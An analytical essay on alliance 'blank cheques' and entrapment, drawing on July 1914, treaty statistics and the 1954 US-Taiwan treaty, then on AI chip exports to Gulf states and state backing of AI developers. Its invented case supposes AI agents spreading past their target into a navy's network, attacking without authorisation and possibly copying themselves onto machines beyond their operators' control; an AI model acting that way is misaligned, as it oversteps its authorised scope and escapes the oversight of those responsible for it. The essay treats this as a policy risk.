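### What the treaty data show

Statistical studies cover more countries and almost two centuries, but they usually rely on a cruder measure, the militarised dispute, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Most such disputes never become wars, so the studies test whether promises make clients bolder but do not show how often a client has pulled its patron into a war.

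Benson applied his typology to alliances from 1816 to 2000 and found that an unconditional compellent alliance, which covers any war whoever starts it, raised the predicted probability that a member would start a dispute by 249 per cent. Conditional compellent alliances, which take effect only if the target refuses a stated demand, had no discernible link with conflict. Deterrent alliances that promise help only if an outsider attacks made such attacks 18 per cent less likely. Other deterrent alliances did not prevent violent conflict, and alliances that let a member strike first could increase it.

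The 249 per cent figure needs some caution. Unconditional compellent alliances are only about a tenth of the total, so a few treaties can strongly affect the result. Governments that already intend to fight are also the most likely to sign such treaties. Germany and Italy signed the Pact of Steel in May 1939, for example, but its wording is unlikely to have caused the invasion of Poland.

In *Ally provocateur*, Benson and colleagues tested moral hazard more directly. They looked at pairs of states that were neighbours or included a major power, and checked for each year whether the first had started a dispute with the second. They counted a state as revisionist if it had publicly said it wanted to change the other's territory, government or policy. They separated out states that also had a compellent, or openly aggressive, alliance against the same target, so that those pacts would not drive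 the result.

| Possible initiator | Observations | Disputes started | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revisionist, with an unconditional deterrent promise | 159 | 109 | 69% |
| Revisionist, without one | 3,067 | 1,505 | 49% |
| Not revisionist, with an unconditional deterrent promise | 10,294 | 21 | 0.2% |
| Not revisionist, without one | 174,806 | 564 | 0.3% |

An unconditional promise of support seems to be dangerous when the state receiving it is revisionist, meaning that it wants to change the status quo, but harmless otherwise. The difference remained after Benson and colleagues controlled for distance, relative power, democracy and other factors. Their coefficients imply that an unconditional promise raised a revisionist state's odds of starting a dispute by about 87 per cent, and a conditional one by about 14 per cent. Among non-revisionist states, those with a conditional promise had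 odds about a third lower than those without one.

This fits July 1914 well, since Austria-Hungary wanted to change Serbia's position by force. But the most important row of the table rests on only 159 observations. Revisionist states also appear to start disputes in half of their years, which is suspiciously often. The indicator of revisionism comes from a project that records disputes, so it may mainly pick up demands that governments made when they were already quarrelling. The data cover only written treaties, so they would include the Dual Alliance of 1879 but not the oral assurance of 6 July 1914.

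### Promises that patrons did not make

Beckley admits that his sample is biased. He studied only military conflicts, so he could not properly count the crises that stayed peaceful because an ally advised restraint. This bias probably makes alliances look more dangerous than they are.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay cite other scholars who argue that leaders who foresee moral hazard may avoid alliances, screen out reckless partners, or write treaties that restrain them. The RAND review found that the United States had allied with states it considered an entrapment risk, but had tried to reduce that risk through conditional terms.

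Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unconditional promise to a revisionist client leads to an unwanted war one time in ten, and a conditional promise one time in two hundred. A patron that makes sixty conditional promises and no unconditional ones has about a 74 per cent chance of never being dragged into such a war. We could not use its record to estimate the risk of unconditional promises. For that, we would need a patron that often gave blank cheques to dissatisfied allies, which sensible patrons rarely do.

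The American record may also be a poor guide to other patrons. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* argues that allies trap superpowers less than they trap great powers. In the Cold War, each superpower mainly had to manage its relationship with the other and gave smaller allies protection in exchange for freedom of action.

In *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma*, Peh, Park and Paik (2026) study South Korea as a client state in three nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18, when it had reason to fear that its patron would start a war on South Korean territory. In their account, strong states worry more about entrapment than abandonment largely because they worry so little about abandonment. Strong states can usually prevent or refuse entrapment, while a weak ally has to fear both risks at once.

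In July 1914 Germany was the stronger ally but feared abandonment as a weak ally would. The American figures probably understate the danger for any patron in that position.

### Was Germany entrapped in 1914?

Theorists have long used 1914 as their main example of entrapment, but Berlin had urged Vienna to attack, so it may not be a good example.

Germany was arguably entrapped. Austria-Hungary would probably not have attacked Serbia without German support, and it carried on when Bethmann Hollweg finally asked it to accept mediation. Germany then entered the world war that he had considered too dangerous to risk.

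The case against calling July 1914 entrapment is that entrapment requires an unwilling patron, and Wilhelm II had promised support even in a war with Russia. Kim's definition also requires the client's policy to go beyond what the allies agreed. An attack on Serbia went beyond the treaty of 1879, but the promise of 5 and 6 July covered it. The order of events also weakens the case for entrapment, because Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August, five days before Austria-Hungary did.

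By a strict definition, 1914 is probably not a case of entrapment. Germany wanted the war on Serbia and had accepted the risk of a war with Russia and France. The war with Britain is the best candidate for entrapment, because Bethmann Hollweg tried to change course once he learned that Britain would probably fight. But Germany's plan to march through Belgium did more to bring Britain in than anything Vienna did.

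Low counts based on a definition that excludes 1914 leave out a catastrophe that followed from giving an ally a free hand. Even a patron that was careless or overconfident when it made its promise has reason to fear such a war.

### What the safeguards cost

A patron can limit its promise to certain attacks or territory. Italy used such a limit in the Triple Alliance to stay neutral in August 1914. In 2020 Armenia fought Azerbaijan without military help from Russia or its other allies in the Collective Security Treaty Organization. Russia held that the treaty covered Armenia itself but not Nagorno-Karabakh, the disputed region where most of the fighting happened. The limit kept Russia out of the war, but Russia lost much of its influence as a result, and Armenia froze its participation in the alliance in 2024.

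A limit of this kind may also show an adversary what it can safely attack. And a client can try to make the other side attack first. Rubin imagines a nationalist Greek government sending a drilling ship into disputed waters to provoke a Turkish attack, so that it can call on France under their defence pact. The limit works only if the patron can tell who really started the fight and is willing to say so.

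Prior consultation gives the patron a chance to object before the client acts. Peh and colleagues describe how allies use consultations to explain how a war would harm them, set conditions for their support, and say which actions they could not endorse. Japan lacked this protection in the late 1950s. It feared that the American bases on its soil would draw it into a war with China or the Soviet Union, and its security treaty gave it no way to influence American decisions.

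Consultation takes time and lets more people learn the secret. The patron also shares responsibility for a plan it has seen. German officials in July 1914 found it convenient to say they had no part in the ultimatum. Consultation also does not oblige the client to listen, as Bethmann Hollweg discovered on 30 July.

A veto over offensive action is a stronger term. It would have given Berlin the power that Bethmann Hollweg declined on 6 July. But a patron with a veto becomes responsible for every operation it allows. The veto also has to exempt self-defence, which the client may interpret broadly.

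Withholding weapons depends less on the client's good faith. In the late 1940s American officials worried that Syngman Rhee, the South Korean president, would invade the North, so they refused to supply his army with tanks or combat aircraft. Rhee did not invade, but in June 1950 North Korea attacked with Soviet tanks, and the South Korean army had little that could stop them. Priebe and colleagues report that US efforts to restrain partners through military and economic aid have sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Germany could hardly have used this method in 1914, because Austria-Hungary made its own artillery and even lent Germany heavy mortars for the attack on Belgium.

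A deliberately vague promise is meant to keep the client cautious, but it can draw the patron in once a crisis begins. In *Absolute Alliances*, a study of American and Soviet nuclear guarantees to allies, Rapp-Hooper (2015) argues that vague, one-sided guarantees are useful for deterrence in ordinary times. In a crisis, however, the patron is inclined to step in to show what its promise means, because the client cannot credibly defend itself. A rival may also misjudge a doubtful promise. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* argues that when an ally is unreliable, its partners and enemies may form conflicting expectations of what it will do, which makes deterrence more likely to fail.

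An expiry date makes the patron decide again whether the promise is worth keeping. But a client may hurry to act before the promise lapses, or an enemy may wait until it has. The Austro-Hungarian army mobilised so slowly that in July 1914 a two-week promise would have been almost useless to Vienna, while a six-week promise might only have strengthened those who wanted to strike at once.

### The treaty with Chiang Kai-shek

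The American treaty with the Republic of China combined several of these safeguards. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists had lost the Chinese civil war in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan. They still claimed to be the government of all China, hoped to reconquer the mainland, and held small islands just off its coast, including Quemoy and Matsu. The Communists began shelling Quemoy in September 1954. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, and George Yeh, the Nationalist foreign minister, signed the treaty on 2 December.

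The treaty covered Taiwan and the nearby Pescadores islands, and other territory only if both governments agreed. It did not mention Quemoy or Matsu. If the enemy attacked, each side would act "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Benson reads this as a promise that the United States might intervene, because Congress could make the final decision. Either side could end the treaty with a year's notice, as the United States eventually did.

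On 10 December Dulles and Yeh exchanged notes, which they at first kept secret. The notes made any Nationalist use of force "a matter of joint agreement", except for emergency action that was clearly self-defence. This applied to the offshore islands as well as Taiwan. The Nationalists also needed American consent before moving jointly supported forces away from Taiwan if this would seriously weaken its defence. Dulles had thus protected Chiang without giving him the right to start a war at American risk.

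Chiang never invaded the mainland. In 1962, when famine had weakened the Communist government, he prepared to invade and asked for American support. President Kennedy refused, and American diplomats told Beijing that the United States would not back an attack. The notes gave Washington a clear right to say no, but they may not have been decisive, because Chiang lacked the ships and aircraft to land a large army without American help.

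The treaty did less to keep Chiang from raising the stakes. In early 1955 he agreed to evacuate the Dachen islands, farther north, with American naval help. Peh and colleagues note that Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed the United States to get his troops off the other disputed islands too, because they feared it would become overcommitted. Chiang refused to leave Quemoy and Matsu, and by 1958 he had stationed about a third of his army there, despite the clause on troop movements.

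When the Communists resumed heavy shelling that August, losing the islands would have meant losing many of the soldiers meant to defend Taiwan. The American navy escorted supply ships to Quemoy. The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict* adds that American leaders feared the effect on friends and enemies of failing to defend an ally. Chiang had made the United States care about territory that the treaty did not cover. In October he accepted a joint statement with Dulles that played down force as a way to regain the mainland, but he kept the islands.

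The treaty kept Chiang from starting a large war but not from taking up positions that might cause one. It can't be blamed for the 1954 crisis, which began three months before the signing. The 1958 crisis is a better example of entanglement, and it suggests that a patron has to watch where its client stations troops as well as whether they attack.

### Do conditions weaken deterrence?

Critics of conditional promises worry that an enemy may hope an argument over who started the war will keep the patron out of it. They also worry that a client that doubts its patron may look for another one, build up its own forces or give in to threats.

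A patron can set conditions on its client's behaviour without creating doubt about its own will to fight. If it says that it will fight whenever somebody attacks its client without provocation, an attacker has as much to fear as it would from a blank cheque. Benson's results support this, because the promises he links to fewer attacks are those that depend on an attack by the other side. In the baseline test by Benson and colleagues, conditional promises also had a small deterrent effect, while unconditional ones had no statistically detectable effect.

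This evidence isn't conclusive. A reduction of 18 per cent is modest, and much of what these treaties prevent is non-violent. Patrons may also give unconditional promises to the allies in most danger, which would make those promises look less effective than they are.

The fear of abandonment is harder to answer, because a restrained ally may resent its patron. But a patron can visibly support its ally while refusing to back a particular military venture. Peh and colleagues describe smaller allies doing much the same when they disagree with the United States, combining objections with clear signs of loyalty. In July 1914 Germany could have repeated its promise to defend Austria-Hungary against a Russian attack while declining to back an attack on Serbia. Vienna would have been angry, but it had stayed in the alliance after Germany withdrew support in 1912.

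The objection is strongest when the client could find another ally and its patron cannot tell who started the fighting, but neither was true for Germany in 1914.

### When may an ally refuse to fight?

If the safeguards fail, the patron may have to choose between fighting a war it does not want and breaking its promise. Rubin asks when it is morally justified to break a defence pact, in which each state promises to help the other if attacked.

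He argues that promises between states create real obligations, so a state may not drop its ally whenever this suits its interests. But he does not think an ally must always fight. Suppose the United States and China are at war, and China credibly threatens South Korea with a massive nuclear attack if it joins. South Korean help would make little difference to the United States but could lead to the deaths of most of South Korea's 52 million people. It is hard to believe that a treaty could oblige South Korea to accept that risk.

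In Rubin's view, an ally may refuse even when its survival is not at stake, provided it reasonably believes that its partner is very likely to entrap it soon. It must also have stated its concerns clearly, through the proper channels, and failed to change the partner's course.

He gives two arguments for this. First, a client that provokes a war and then invokes a defence pact is exploiting its ally's promise for a purpose the ally never agreed to, so it loses its right to help until it changes its behaviour. Second, North Korea would be less likely to provoke a war if it knew that China would stay out of it, and the alliance could still protect it against real attacks.

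One objection is that nobody can be sure entrapment is coming. Rubin replies that the same is true of an enemy attack, yet most people accept that a state may strike first when an attack is imminent and nearly certain. A second objection is that a refusal could do the client more harm than the war would do its ally. Rubin answers that the client is to blame for the danger, and that the ally can reverse a refusal but cannot undo a war. Rubin's first argument would not have helped Germany in late July 1914, because Austria-Hungary was using the promise for the purpose Germany had approved.

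## What would change if the ally being backed had advanced AI?

A blank cheque would be more dangerous if the ally had advanced AI, because the ally could do more damage than its size suggests, act before its patron noticed, and leave the victim unsure whom to blame. But a patron that supplies the ally's chips, cloud computing or AI models may be able to cut them off, whereas Berlin had no way to halt Vienna's army. The United States already supplies AI chips to Gulf states. Its published terms are mostly meant to keep the technology from China and other unapproved users, and leave the buyers largely free to use it as they choose.

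### How a small war might draw in the great powers

Most research on AI and war is about great powers fighting each other directly. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, ask instead how civil wars, proxy wars and wars involving smaller states could lead to a great-power war. Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia would count as such a conflict. They multiply four factors:

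risk = R_NGPC × R_inv × R_esc × (1 − R_de)

- R_NGPC is how often smaller conflicts break out.
- R_inv is the share of them in which great powers get involved on opposing sides.
- R_esc is the share of those in which their involvement creates pressure towards a direct war.
- R_de is the share of these dangerous cases in which they manage to calm things down.

The first factor is a rate of conflicts, so the result makes more sense as the number of great-power wars to expect in a year. Kempkey and colleagues instead call it the probability of a great-power war given a smaller conflict.

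The formula comes without numbers, but invented ones can show how it behaves. Suppose five smaller conflicts break out each year, great powers take opposing sides in 20 per cent of them, dangerous pressure follows in 10 per cent of those, and de-escalation works 95 per cent of the time. The result is 0.005 great-power wars a year, or one every 200 years. If de-escalation worked 90 per cent of the time, the risk would double. Great powers would have to take opposing sides in 40 per cent of conflicts to have the same effect. When de-escalation nearly always works, even a slight decline in its success rate greatly increases the risk of war.

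The most direct route to a great-power war is through proxies and alliance entrapment. Great powers back opposite sides in a conflict, and then accidental contact between their forces, or commitments they find hard to abandon, push them towards war with each other. Kempkey and colleagues give three current examples. Chinese pressure on Philippine ships in the South China Sea could trigger the American defence treaty with the Philippines. India and Pakistan now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. At least six outside states are supplying material support in Sudan's civil war. The Philippine case resembles entanglement more than July 1914, because China, rather than the ally, would provoke the crisis.

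The main evidence against this worry is the Cold War, when dozens of proxy conflicts produced no direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues argue that the risk was high and that good management prevented a war. They point out that American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984. They also cite a study of 58 cases in which great powers had committed themselves to defending allies. In 41 per cent of those cases, the adversary escalated anyway.

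The false alarms are weak evidence that proxy wars were likely to spread, since they show a danger of accidental nuclear war. The record of zero direct wars also depends on counting only the two superpowers, because Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years. Even a true zero would be only weak evidence that the risk was low. If forty proxy conflicts each had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a superpower war, there would still be a 45 per cent chance of seeing none.

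In their account, the danger was contained by communication channels between the superpowers, hours to make decisions, nuclear red lines that both sides recognised, and loose ties between patrons and proxies, which let a patron disown what its proxy did. The treaty of 1879 had left Germany some freedom to disown Austria-Hungary's actions, but Wilhelm II gave it up when he promised his support at a lunch in July 1914.

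Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI will probably draw great powers into more conflicts, increase the pressure to escalate and make de-escalation harder. They think it "somewhat likely" that the risk of great-power war through proxies will rise, but that the increase may be small. Their probabilities are for the direction of change, not its size, and all assume that smaller states get access to capable AI. They also accept that AI could improve early warning and crisis communication. Nothing in the Cold War record supports a less cautious conclusion.

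### An invented case

In an invented case, a client has a border dispute with a neighbour that the patron's rival is arming. The patron and the rival both have nuclear weapons. The patron has promised to support the client whatever it does about the dispute, and has sold it the chips for a large data centre.

One Friday evening the client's army uses a group of AI agents to disrupt the scheduling software at the rival's ports, hoping to delay a weapons shipment. By Sunday the agents have spread into a network that the rival's navy also uses, and some of its warships cannot refuel. The patron first hears about the operation from the rival's ambassador.

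The client has interfered with a great power's navy despite having almost none of its own. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers, gives some reasons to expect such interference. Miles Brundage argues in it that AI will greatly lower the barriers to cyberwarfare and to making biological weapons. James Fearon worries that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, could put weapons of mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. A small state could presumably do at least as much. It would also need its patron less when it attacked, so a refusal of support might not stop it, whereas a German refusal would probably have stopped Vienna.

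Fearon doubts, however, that such AI will let anyone disarm a nuclear power, because the defender can use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons, while the attacker can never test its plan in real conditions. The rival in the invented case would therefore keep its deterrent and have strong reasons not to attack a nuclear-armed patron over stranded ships. In 1914, by contrast, Germany could hope to win a war against Russia and France.

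But the rival's leaders must act on what they believe at the time. Karl Mueller, another contributor, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if such a strike is technically impossible. Leaders who find their fleet short of fuel on a Sunday morning may not assume that a small country was only trying to delay some crates.

The client's speed is the clearest difference from 1914. Vienna took weeks to deliver its ultimatum and prepare its army, but in the invented case everything happened in a weekend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that automating warfare will leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914*, James Lindsay reports from a conversation with the historian Odd Arne Westad that Westad's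 main lesson from 1914 is to end small conflicts before they grow. Lindsay thinks this may matter even more now that AI is taking some decisions out of human hands.

Berlin had time to restrain Vienna in July 1914, though, and instead urged it to hurry. Speed is a problem only if the patron would have used the extra time to restrain its client. The patron's intelligence services might also notice preparations for an attack on a great power's ports, although AI would shorten the preparations too. The client might be able to stop its software faster than Conrad could turn his trains around, provided the agents had not copied themselves onto machines the client did not control.

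### Who knew, and who gets the blame?

A patron may find it hard to see what its client is doing with AI. In 1914 a military attaché could count the divisions leaving a railway station, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted like planes or missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, write that AI's civilian and military uses are often functionally identical. A data centre being used to attack a port looks much the same from outside as one processing tax returns.

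The client may not know exactly what happened either. Kempkey and colleagues warn that autonomous systems in a proxy war could misidentify targets or attack a great power's forces without authorisation. In the invented case, the client's government could sincerely but wrongly assure its patron that it had attacked only the ports.

On the other hand, a patron whose companies run the client's computers could see much more of the client's plans than Berlin ever saw of Vienna's. It could keep records of who used the machines and require the client to report military uses. But a patron with those records could no longer plausibly claim that the client's actions had surprised it. Kempkey and colleagues also think that AI-enabled surveillance and intelligence sharing could draw great powers deeper into their proxies' wars.

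The rival has to decide whom to hold responsible. Everyone in July 1914 knew whose guns were shelling Belgrade, even if they suspected that Berlin had encouraged the attack. In the invented case, the rival traces the attack to a data centre full of the patron's chips, perhaps running a model made by one of the patron's companies. The rival cannot easily tell whether the patron ordered the attack, tolerated it or knew nothing about it. A third party could also have staged the attack, a kind of deception that Rendall and colleagues think AI will make easier.

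The patron's denial would be true, but Germany falsely denied having known the text of the ultimatum to Serbia. If the rival retaliates against the patron, even more of the loss shifts from the client to the patron.

Uncertainty about who was behind an attack may also hold the rival back. Mueller regards this uncertainty as a weakness of deterrence, since threats to punish covert attacks work badly if nobody can identify the attacker. But the uncertainty also gives a government an excuse not to retaliate. Kempkey and colleagues cite the fighting in eastern Ukraine from 2014 to 2022, in which Russia pursued its aims through proxies without clashing directly with another great power. In their view, the escalation came when Russia dropped the proxies and invaded openly.

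Deniability helped Russia because Russia wanted the fighting and preferred not to admit its part, but it would not help a patron that wanted to prove its innocence. That patron would need records it could show to its rival, and these might reveal a great deal about its own technology as well as its client's.

### Could the patron switch it off?

Germany could threaten to stay out of a war, but it could not disable Austria-Hungary's troops or guns. A patron that supplies AI may be able to disable the AI, depending on what it supplies. In the table, "weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer.

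| What the patron supplies | What it can stop | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model on a company's servers | All use of that model, almost at once | Work with any other model |
| Cloud computing in the patron's own data centres | The client's work there | Copies of models and data kept elsewhere |
| Chips in the client's data centres | New deliveries, spare parts and technical support | The chips already installed |
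| A model's weights | Later versions | The model itself |

If the client's agents had depended on a model running on the patron's servers, the patron could have halted them on Saturday, assuming it knew about them. It could also have blocked the client's cyber operations while leaving its air defences running. Threatening to stay out of a war is cruder, because staying out would expose the client to every enemy at once.

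This leverage fails if the client can manage without the patron. Kempkey and colleagues expect that smaller states and armed groups may get capable AI from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. A client's own engineers may also be able to train models. Few small states can make advanced chips, but a rich one can stockpile them. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* cites sources saying in 2025 that the United Arab Emirates could be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. A client with a few years' supply could keep working through a long embargo, and no embargo would take effect quickly enough to stop an operation that ends in a weekend.

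A cut-off also shares the weakness of Bethmann Hollweg's telegrams, since the client has to believe the patron would go through with it. If the client's defences relied on the same systems, switching everything off in the middle of a war would be complete abandonment. A patron afraid of losing its client would hesitate. Other clients would learn from the example and look for a second supplier.

The threat to cut off a client's access is probably most useful before a crisis, as a written term specifying which actions will end that access. A patron that has promised not to interfere can still cut the client off, but it will have to do so in a hurry, and the client will have had no reason to expect it.

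### What the Gulf states get, and on what terms

American policy has moved away from general rules towards deals with particular countries. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would give buyers that accepted certain safety and security measures access to the most advanced models and the large clusters of chips needed to train them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The Trump administration announced in May that it was rescinding the rule.

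That month it made an agreement with the United Arab Emirates. The Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* describes a planned five-gigawatt data centre cluster in Abu Dhabi, starting with one gigawatt, that must meet American security standards. In return, Reuters reported, the Emirates promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, bring their national security rules closer to American ones, and prevent the diversion of American technology.

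In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, Al Otaiba says the safeguards (regular audits, outside validation and oversight by both governments) protect the chips against diversion and unauthorised access. A cyberattack ordered by the Emirati government would be neither. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* reports that a later version of the system, built by the Abu Dhabi company G42, is supposed to replace periodic audits with tracking. That might give Washington a better view of how its partner uses the technology, but it would not by itself give Washington a right to forbid any use.

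The AI memorandum that Saudi Arabia signed with the United States in November 2025 is not a security guarantee, let alone a blank cheque. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) lists the memorandum separately from a Strategic Defense Agreement signed at the same time. The fact sheet mentions stronger deterrence, arms sales and Saudi payments towards American costs, but no American promise to defend the kingdom. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia, US sign strategic AI partnership* (2025) quotes a joint statement that calls the AI deal an "economic security partnership".

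According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and the Saudi company Humain then each received permission to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. In March 2026 American and Emirati officials met in Washington, and the United States restated its conditional commitment to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance", as Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports. The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026) adds that the Emirati side wanted closer alignment with American technology while keeping sovereign control over its own decisions.

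In July the terms became much easier. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out the current rule:

- Emirati government agencies, including the defence ministry and the armed forces, can receive advanced AI chips without a licence. State-owned companies and government contractors are not covered.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42 can too, but their approval expires on 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply again.
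- So can eight American companies, among them Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.
- Other companies need a licence or a place on the approved list. The secretary of commerce has 30 days to decide on a request to join it.

Approval does not override the general export rules on forbidden users and purposes, such as work on chemical or biological weapons, and Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) says exporters should keep checking customers, end uses and sanctions. But the July rule removed some restrictions, including those on supplying items for missiles and drones with a range of 300 kilometres or more. It does not require the Emirates to consult Washington before using AI in an attack, and it does not list states they may not target. Confidential agreements may contain such terms, but the published ones do not.

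Washington can write stricter conditions, as it did in January 2026 when it set terms for selling certain chips to China in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and cloud providers must promise not to pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission. Being stricter with a rival than with a partner makes sense if the danger is that the rival will get stronger, but the partner's conduct matters more if the danger is entrapment.

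Much less is public about China's terms for its own partners. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, but Russia is not a small client, and the estimate doesn't cover what China asks in return. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their models. Beijing cannot take these back, so it has very little control over what a partner does with them.

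### The race as a reason for lenient terms

American officials connect these exports with competition. The Department of Commerce said the Gulf approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". When the Department of Commerce (2026) announced a new phase of its AI exports programme in March, an under secretary said American leadership in AI depended on exporting it to allies. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers complete packages. These include chips, data storage, models and security, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). Approved groups may get faster licence reviews and priority for federal finance, but the programme excludes Chinese companies and technology.

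*US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) points to motives besides the race, namely the Emirates' growing importance in American strategy towards Iran and the revenue for American companies. The July rule cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the Emirates' help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

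Bethmann Hollweg feared losing his ally to the other camp. A similar fear would explain why American conditions deal so thoroughly with China and so little with what the Gulf states themselves might do. The fear is better founded than his was, because a Gulf state could buy at least some of its AI from China, while Vienna had no obvious alternative ally. A defender of lenient terms could argue that they make the client dependent on American technology and so strengthen a later threat to withdraw it. This is plausible if the client does not stockpile the technology first and the United States is willing to use the threat.

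Racing may also make governments less careful about what they supply. Brundage argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. A government that thinks China will supply its ally if it doesn't has a similar reason to ask few questions.

The race could endanger even a cautious ally. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) considers a scenario in which superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. A rival that expected this might attack the data centres before the work was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. The paper discusses American data centres, but the same reasoning would apply to a very large American-backed cluster in Abu Dhabi.

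The United States could then be drawn into a war even if its partner had done nothing reckless. This would be entanglement, and conditions on the partner's behaviour would not prevent it. The argument depends on superintelligence being able to defeat a nuclear power, which Fearon doubts. Rendall and colleagues also do not think that China is yet determined to race for superintelligence.

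## What happens when a government backs an AI developer without conditions?

A government that covers an AI developer's losses and asks for nothing in return gives the developer a reason to take more risk, much as Germany's blank cheque did for Austria-Hungary. No government is publicly known to have gone quite that far. In the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, companies get federal contracts, help with electricity and very light regulation. No federal guarantee of their debts has been disclosed, although OpenAI's finance chief suggested one in November 2025.

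### Six kinds of support

| Support | Who decides | What the developer gains | Who pays if things go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan guarantee | A government department, within limits set by the legislature | Larger and cheaper loans | Taxpayers, who repay the lenders |
| Equity stake | The government as investor | Money it need not pay back | Taxpayers, who also share any profit |
| Purchase contract | The agency that buys | Predictable income | The agency, if it must pay for something it cannot use |
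| Limit on liability | The legislature | Smaller damages, cheaper insurance | The people harmed, unless the state compensates them |
| Exemption from regulation | The legislature or a regulator | Faster and cheaper releases | The people the rules would have protected |
| Diplomatic cover | The head of government and the foreign ministry | Less fear of foreign fines and prosecutions | Victims abroad, and relations with their government |

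Guarantees, stakes and contracts appear in a budget, so somebody usually has to defend them. Limits on liability, exemptions and diplomatic favours cost the government almost nothing when it grants them, so they are easier to give away. Germany's blank cheque to Austria-Hungary also cost no money when Germany gave it on 6 July 1914.

Most of these have some American precedent. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small sum beside the cost of their data centres. In August the government acquired about a tenth of Intel, though Intel makes chips rather than leading AI models. The same month, President Trump gave diplomatic cover to the whole American technology industry by threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to it. A Senate bill that year proposed protecting developers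 from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models.

Federal lending helps AI developers indirectly. *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid* (Patteson, 2026) describes a $3.26 billion loan for roughly 100 transmission projects, meant to help meet demand from data centres. Power lines would probably still be useful if an AI company failed, so the loan is much safer than guaranteeing the company's own debts.

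Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general.) The companies promised internal controls on their most advanced models, a separate team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by independent directors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legal requirements and sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Existing law still applies, and the accord leaves room for later legislation.

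*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders would collect the gains, but most of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a developer has some protection against the worst outcomes even without government support.

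### The dispute over a federal backstop

In early November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said a government "backstop" could help attract investment in AI data centres, whose useful life is uncertain. She said federal loan guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing" and let OpenAI borrow more, according to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025). The company's plans were going to cost more than $1 trillion. After an outcry, she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

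On 6 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. In the same post, quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025), he wrote that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. But in an interview released the same day and quoted by Common Dreams, he said he expected the government to end up as AI's "insurer of last resort", given the size of AI's economic impact.

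Altman could believe both things without contradiction. But lenders care about being repaid, and they may lend at low interest rates to a company they expect the government to rescue. An expected rescue can therefore encourage risk-taking just as a written guarantee can, but it gives the government no chance to attach terms.

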